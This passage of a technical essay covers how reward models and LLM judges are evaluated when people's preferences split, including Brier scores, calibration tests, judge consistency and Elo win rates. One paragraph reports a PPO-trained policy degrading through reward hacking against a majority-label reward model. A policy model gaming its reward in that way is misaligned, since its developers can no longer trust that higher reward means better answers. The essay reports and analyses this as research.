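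Order consistency also assumes that a true order exists. Sun and colleagues treat a label that conflicts with the order of the true scores as an annotator's error, which fits the confidence reading and some versions of the choice-propensity reading. Their theorem about recovering this order requires a model that matches more than 85% of the labels, but on pairs where people split 60 to 40, no model can match more than 60%. They also propose a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry, a classifier that takes one response and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's output estimates how often the response beats a random opponent, which is the quantity Borda count uses. In a divided population, the classifier would therefore probably rank the hint above the candid answer in the three-answer example too.

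An experiment by Fang and colleagues illustrates that a reward model's ranking of responses isn't all that matters in training. They used reward models trained on MultiPref both to pick the best of up to 64 sampled responses and to train a policy with PPO, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. The Bradley–Terry models trained on vote fractions and on majority labels performed similarly at picking responses. In PPO training, the majority-label model soon led to worse responses, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Its larger reward differences may be part of the reason, since both runs used a β of 0.02 and the same β restrains a policy less when rewards are further apart. Testing this explanation would require adjusting β to the scale of each model's rewards, which the experiment didn't do.

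## Evaluation: accuracy, calibration, win rates and model judges

Most benchmarks for reward models record one winner per pair and report accuracy, the percentage of pairs on which the model gives the winner the higher score. If 60% of people prefer the candid loan answer (A), even a model that predicts this share perfectly can match only 60% of their votes. An accuracy of 60% can therefore be the best possible result or a poor one, depending on what the labels record.

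### Accuracy and scoring rules on split pairs

Suppose that people's preferences split 60 to 40 on every pair in a test, and call the more popular response A. A model that always picks A matches a single vote 60% of the time, and no other rule does better. If the labels record the population's majority choice, the same model scores 100%. But benchmarks usually have only a few votes per pair. With three annotators per pair, the majority favors A on an average of 65% of pairs, which is therefore the highest expected accuracy.

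When some pairs divide people more evenly than others, the highest accuracy a model can expect against single votes is the average share of people who prefer the more popular response. This is 75% if half the pairs split 60 to 40 and half split 90 to 10. A model can't be expected to beat 75% on that test, but the same score on pairs where people are unanimous would mean it picked the wrong response a quarter of the time.

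Whether a model could beat the 60% ceiling depends on what the probability means. If people differ but each always makes the same choice, a model given each voter's identity could predict every vote, but if everyone's choices vary at random with the same probabilities, the voter's identity would not help. If the probability means confidence that a response is better, the labels are reference answers, and 60% is the best possible accuracy only with the evidence available now, so a model that could check the facts might reach 100%.

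Accuracy also treats a prediction of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Scoring rules use the probability itself. For a prediction q on a 60–40 pair, the expected Brier score against a single vote is

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)².

The lowest possible score is therefore 0.24, at q = 0.6. The table shows how the choice of label changes which prediction looks best.

| Prediction for A | Accuracy, single votes | Brier score, single votes | Brier score, majority label | Squared distance from the true share |
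|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |

If 60% of people prefer a response, the expected Brier score is lowest at a prediction of 1 when the labels are majority votes, but at 0.6 when they are single votes. The same is true of log loss, which against single votes averages 0.673 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.984 for a prediction of 0.9. A developer who wants population shares but selects models by their Brier score against majority labels will tend to select overconfident ones.

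When the correct prediction is 0.6, predicting 0.6 instead of 0.5 improves the expected Brier score on single votes by only 0.01. It takes about 400 votes for an improvement of that size to reach two standard errors.

A Brier score is also hard to interpret without knowing how divided people are. A score of 0.24 is the best possible on 60–40 pairs but poor on 95–5 pairs, where the minimum is about 0.05. Developers can estimate the minimum by having two people judge each pair. If a share p of people prefer one response, two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) and the lowest possible score is p(1 − p), so the minimum is half the disagreement rate. If people disagree on 30% of pairs, the minimum is 0.15. A model that scores 0.20 then has an average squared error of 0.05 in predicting the true shares, or a typical error of about 22 percentage points.

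### Three calibration tests

A prediction of 0.6 is calibrated if the predicted event happens 60% of the time. Researchers can test a reward model's calibration against fresh votes, vote shares or reference answers, and a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of 0.6 in each of 1,000 pairs. For fresh votes, researchers ask one new person about each pair and check whether about 600 choose A. For vote shares, they ask many people about every pair and check whether each share is near 0.6. For reference answers, they check whether A is the correct response in about 600 pairs.

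| What the 1,000 pairs are like | Fresh votes | Vote shares | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 60–40, and the majority is always right | Pass | Pass | Fail: A is right on 100% of pairs |
| Everyone picks A on 600 pairs and B on 400, and they are always right | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A gets 90% of votes on half the pairs and 30% on the rest, and the majority is always right | Pass | Fail | Fail: A is right on 50% of pairs |
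| Every pair splits 60–40, and the majority is right on 600 pairs | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The model passes the test against fresh votes in every row because that test only checks an average over pairs. It passes in the third row even though its prediction is wrong by 30 points on every pair. Singer and colleagues test vote shares against reference answers, and require the test to hold for minority answers too. If four options have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the votes on a set of questions, the second option has to be correct on 20% of them.

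Researchers often use the majority's choice as the reference answer, which penalizes a model for predicting shares correctly. Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) with about 1,500 pairs of sentences. A hundred people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers tested an ideal predictor that reproduced the vote shares exactly. It picked the majority's answer every time, but its average confidence in that answer was 75%, which gave it an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, had an error of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the ideal predictor.

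Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment removed some very large errors but made some of the best predictions worse. The test used sentence pairs on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so the problem would be smaller on ordinary data.

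Baan and colleagues therefore propose comparing predictions with the vote shares on each item. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that this defines calibration as matching the share of annotators, although a share of 0.6 understates the majority's chance of being right when judges make independent mistakes. The paper adds that this applies only in some domains. I think both sides are right, but they are predicting different events. The predicted share of votes should be 0.6 here, while the predicted probability that the majority's answer is correct should often be higher.

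None of the three tests distinguishes the choice-propensity reading from the population-share reading, because none includes repeated answers from the same person on the same pair. Researchers could separate the readings by giving the predictor each person's earlier answer to a pair and testing it on that person's next answer to the same pair. If each person's choice is fixed, the first answer predicts the second perfectly, and the Brier score can fall to 0. If everyone has the same probability of choosing each response, the first answer doesn't improve the prediction, and the best possible score remains 0.24.

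### Training a judge to predict a share

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, asking them which of two responses is better. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train such judges to estimate the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a given population would prefer response B to response A. They allow each annotator to have their own probability of choosing B and treat fixed preferences as a special case. The target is therefore the share of the population that would choose B at the time of asking, whether or not individuals would repeat their answers.

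The judge reads both responses together and writes the probability as text. It doesn't score each response separately, so Li and colleagues don't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Their experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn what share of people prefer a response, but not whether the sigmoid of a reward difference gives the right share.

They compare two training methods with equal annotation budgets. Supervised training uses 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the judge learns to reproduce text that contains the vote share. Reinforcement learning uses 50,000 prompts with one vote each. The judge outputs a probability q, and the training program compares it with the vote y, which is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. In one version, the reward is

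1 − (q − y)².

The judge's reward is one minus the Brier score. If 60% of the population prefers B, the judge's average reward is 0.76 if it answers 0.6, 0.75 if it answers 0.5, and only 0.60 if it answers 1. It can therefore learn the share even though it sees at most one vote per pair. A second version uses the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the observed vote, and in theory leads to the same answer.

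The reward has to use the squared difference. Suppose it were 1 minus the absolute difference and the true share were 0.6. The judge would get an average reward of 0.52 by answering 0.6 and 0.60 by answering 1, so it would learn to give answers that are too extreme. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, use an absolute difference to train models that detect sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. Each text has three to six annotators, so the distortion is much smaller than with single votes, but with four annotators and a true share of 0.6, the average reward is still highest for an answer of 0.5.

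The confidence score used by Lu and colleagues can also be read in two ways. They prompt the model for a score based on how clear and complete the evidence is, but the reward compares that score with the share of annotators who chose the label. After training, a score of 0.6 should mean that about 60% of annotators would choose the label, although a user could easily take it as the chance that the label is correct.

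Li and colleagues tested their judges on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each and measured the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. In the table, "Logits" means the probabilities an untrained judge assigns to the words "A" and "B" when giving its verdict.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, logits | 0.1162 | 0.1775 |
| Untrained, fraction of 30 runs | 0.1217 | 0.1840 |
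| Untrained, logits with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.1173 |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.0972 | 0.1143 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.0934 | 0.1192 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0893 |

The Brier reward gave the best result for both models. For Gemma, it reduced the typical error from 34 percentage points to 28. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of a share, but this accounts for at most 0.025 of the remaining mean squared error of 0.0764. The typical error in predicting the true share is therefore still at least 23 points, enough to confuse a 60–40 split with an 83–17 one.

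Temperature scaling alone achieved about four fifths of Gemma's improvement over logits and two thirds of Qwen's. It also predicted shares better than Gemma's supervised training did. But it can't change which response the judge favors, whereas reinforcement learning with the Brier reward raised Gemma's agreement with the majority verdict from 81% to 87%.

When Li and colleagues applied the Brier reward to vote shares from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, Qwen did worse than with single votes on 50,000 prompts. The variety of prompts therefore seems to matter more than the precision of each label.

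Li and colleagues convert each vote share into a single winner before they measure calibration. This creates the problem that Baan and colleagues identified, since a judge that correctly predicts a vote share of 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.16 instead of 0. The squared difference between the prediction and the vote share better measures what Li and colleagues set out to achieve.

### Whose share did the judge learn?

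Li and colleagues generated this experiment's votes, about 110,000 in all, with Google's language model Gemini-2.5-Flash because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. Before each vote, they gave the model one of seven personas at random, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concise writing. The everyday user persona had four times the weight of any other. Gemini's answers also varied because the researchers sampled them at random.

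A share of 0.6 in these data therefore means that one language model chose a response 60% of the time across a designed mix of instructions. The split could arise because personas consistently disagree with each other or because a single persona gives different answers on different runs. The experiment shows that a judge can learn such a frequency from single votes, but not that the frequency matches the share in any human population.

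A separate test used human labels for about 1,000 pairs from the PandaLM dataset, with the majority verdict of three experts as the correct answer. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores were much closer, at 0.622 for Gemma and 0.618 for GPT-4. F1 gives equal weight to wins, losses and ties and also accounts for false alarms. The test covers only the choice of winner, so it can't show whether 60% of people agree when the judge outputs 0.6.

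Li and colleagues also tested the judges on JudgeBench, whose pairs have verifiable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The trained Gemma judge picked the right response on 46.6% of them, close to the 44.6% of Gemini-1.5-pro. Li and colleagues conclude that training on preference shares did not hurt performance on objective tasks. But the comparison leaves out the untrained Gemma, so we can't tell how much the training changed its accuracy. They describe the judge's uncertainty as aleatoric, which fits a judge trained on preference shares. To use its probabilities as confidence that a response is correct, we would need to test their calibration against reference answers.

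A judge that reads two responses together can also change its probability when they switch places. If the judge ignored position, A's probability would be the same in both orders. Li and colleagues measured how far predictions were from this symmetry, and the average deviation for Gemma fell from 0.19 with logits to 0.10 with the Brier reward. A deviation of 0.10 could mean that A's probability is 0.6 in one order and 0.5 in the other. Bradley–Terry reward models avoid this problem because they score each response separately, so order has no effect and the probabilities for A and B always add up to 1.

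### How often a judge repeats its verdict

Developers sometimes run a model judge several times and treat the fraction of verdicts for A as a preference probability. That fraction estimates the judge's own probability of choosing A. If a judge picks the candid loan answer in six runs out of ten, this describes how the judge behaves with that prompt and those settings, while the people it is supposed to represent may all prefer the same answer.

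In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how consistently three model judges repeated their own verdicts by running each judge three times with identical prompts and settings. One test used 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which judges choose between two chatbots' conversations or declare a tie. Across each judge's three runs, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen 3.

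Qwen 3, the most consistent of the model judges, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. If it never declared ties and was equally unsure about every comparison, it would have chosen its favored response about 85% of the time. The same 61.3% would also result if it had a firm verdict on 48% of comparisons and guessed between the two responses on the rest.

Different human judges agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.478, not far below Qwen 3's agreement with itself. But Qwen 3's verdicts could vary most on the pairs that people find easy, so the similar figures don't show that it reproduces human disagreement. We also can't compare its consistency with that of individual people, because the benchmark has no repeated judgments by the same person. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting them, as the memory study did on a small scale.

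Developers can change how often a model judge picks a response by changing its sampling temperature, but this doesn't affect how many people prefer that response. Suppose a judge gives its verdict in one word and picks A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 1.5. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 2.25, so the judge picks A 69% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it always picks A.

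When Li and colleagues increased the number of runs from 10 to 30, the untrained Gemma judge's squared error fell only from 0.1248 to 0.1217. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of the judge's propensity, but most of the error comes from the gap between that propensity and the share the researchers wanted to predict.

Repeated runs can be more helpful when the question has a correct answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier also asked the judges whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles and compared the verdicts with human labels. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

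| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority verdict from three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than the verdict from one run, as expected if some of the judge's mistakes were random. Turning off sampling makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. The researchers say this hurts performance, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Consistency by itself is weak evidence that a judge is right, because a judge with a consistent bias would pass any repeat test.

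### Model scores where people disagree

A developer who doesn't need to know the share on each pair might need only a good prediction of average human ratings. Jiang and colleagues tested how well scores track these averages as disagreement increases. In addition to the 500 pairs described earlier, they collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The language models' scores reflected how probable each response was as a continuation of the prompt.

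All three kinds of scores correlated much less with human averages on responses that divided people. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, the correlation was 0.38 across all 750 responses, 0.15 on the 123 with the most varied ratings and 0.03 on the top 105. The last two figures are too close to distinguish with so few responses, but both are well below 0.38.

The average ratings of contested responses vary less, which can itself lower the correlation, so a lower correlation doesn't show that the models judge these responses less accurately. If the averages in the contested group were only a third as spread out as in the full set, and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.38 would fall to about 0.14. This could account for most of the drop. A fairer test would compare the contested responses with responses people agreed on whose average ratings covered an equally narrow range.

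For pairs, the measure of disagreement creates another difficulty. Jiang and colleagues define it as

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes.

If 15 of 25 people choose A and 10 choose B, the disagreement is 0.4. A 13 to 12 split gives 0.48. But if all 25 people call the pair a tie, the disagreement is 0.5, the highest possible value, even though everyone agrees. A set of pairs selected in this way can therefore include both pairs that people consider equal and pairs that strongly divide them. The entropy of the votes, which the researchers use for the single ratings, would be zero for a unanimous tie.

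The researchers compare scores with averages because several answers to an open-ended question can be equally good overall even when individuals prefer different ones. They argue that reward models should give such answers similar scores. Similar scores suit a developer who wants to maximize the average rating, but not one who wants to personalize answers.

### Win rates and leaderboards

Leaderboards combine votes over many prompts to compare whole models. A rating gap of d points on the Elo scale predicts a win rate of

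1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. The size of the lead and the evidence for it are separate quantities, as the following table shows. The last column assumes that every possible win rate was equally likely before the votes came in.

| Votes for model A | Win rate | 95% interval | Elo lead | Confidence that the true win rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
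| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–74% | 70 | 92% |
| 3,000 of 5,000 | 60% | 58.6–61.4% | 70 | Above 99.99% |
| 25,500 of 50,000 | 51% | 50.6–51.4% | 7 | Above 99.99% |

In the last row, voters are almost evenly divided, but A almost certainly has the majority. Someone could carelessly describe this result as either "A is better with 51% probability" or "A is almost certainly better". A reader choosing a model needs to know that the lead is only seven points, while the certainty matters mainly to whoever ranks the models.

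Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote on answers from anonymous models, has listed each model's rating with a 95% interval and the number of votes. The difference between two ratings gives the predicted win rate, and the intervals show how precisely the votes determine the ratings. Two ratings can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. If each rating has an independent margin of error of 4 points, their difference has a margin of about 5.7, so a lead of 7 points is distinguishable from zero.

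These intervals describe the voters who took part and the prompts they wrote, and they assume the votes are independent. Suppose the 50,000 votes came from 5,000 people who voted ten times each, with a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person. The standard error would then be 38% larger, and the interval would widen to 50.4–51.6%. More votes from the same voters wouldn't correct for differences between them and a product's users.

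Ties also affect what a win rate means. If A wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 60%. But only 50% of voters preferred A, or 62.5% of those with a preference. A leaderboard should therefore state how it counts ties if its win rate is to be read as a share of people.

Model A's 60% win rate over many prompts also doesn't mean that 60% of people prefer its answer to each prompt. Everyone could prefer model A's answers on the 60% of prompts that ask for advice and model B's on the 40% that involve coding. A user who only writes code would be better off with model B. To predict which answer people will prefer on a particular prompt, developers need results for similar prompts or several votes on the same pair of answers.

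Model judges can estimate win rates cheaply, but their errors on individual prompts may cancel out or add up. Li and colleagues compared their Qwen judges with human votes on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena conversations. The human votes gave Gemma 1.0 a win rate of 43.4% against Gemma 1.1, while the judges' estimates ranged from 31% to 74%. The trained judges were closer to the human result than the untrained ones. Even the best estimate, 36.6%, was about seven points too low, which is more than the human figure's sampling margin of about three points if the votes are independent. Gemma 1.0 trailed Gemma 1.1 by 46 Elo points based on the human votes and by 95 based on the best judge's estimate.

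Running a judge many times can make its estimate look far more precise than it is. If a judge evaluates 50 prompts 100 times each and favors A in 3,000 of the 5,000 verdicts, the simple formula gives an interval of 58.6–61.4%. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on a given prompt, there are only 50 independent results, 30 of them for A. The interval for the judge's win rate on new prompts is then 46–74%. This interval still describes only the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.
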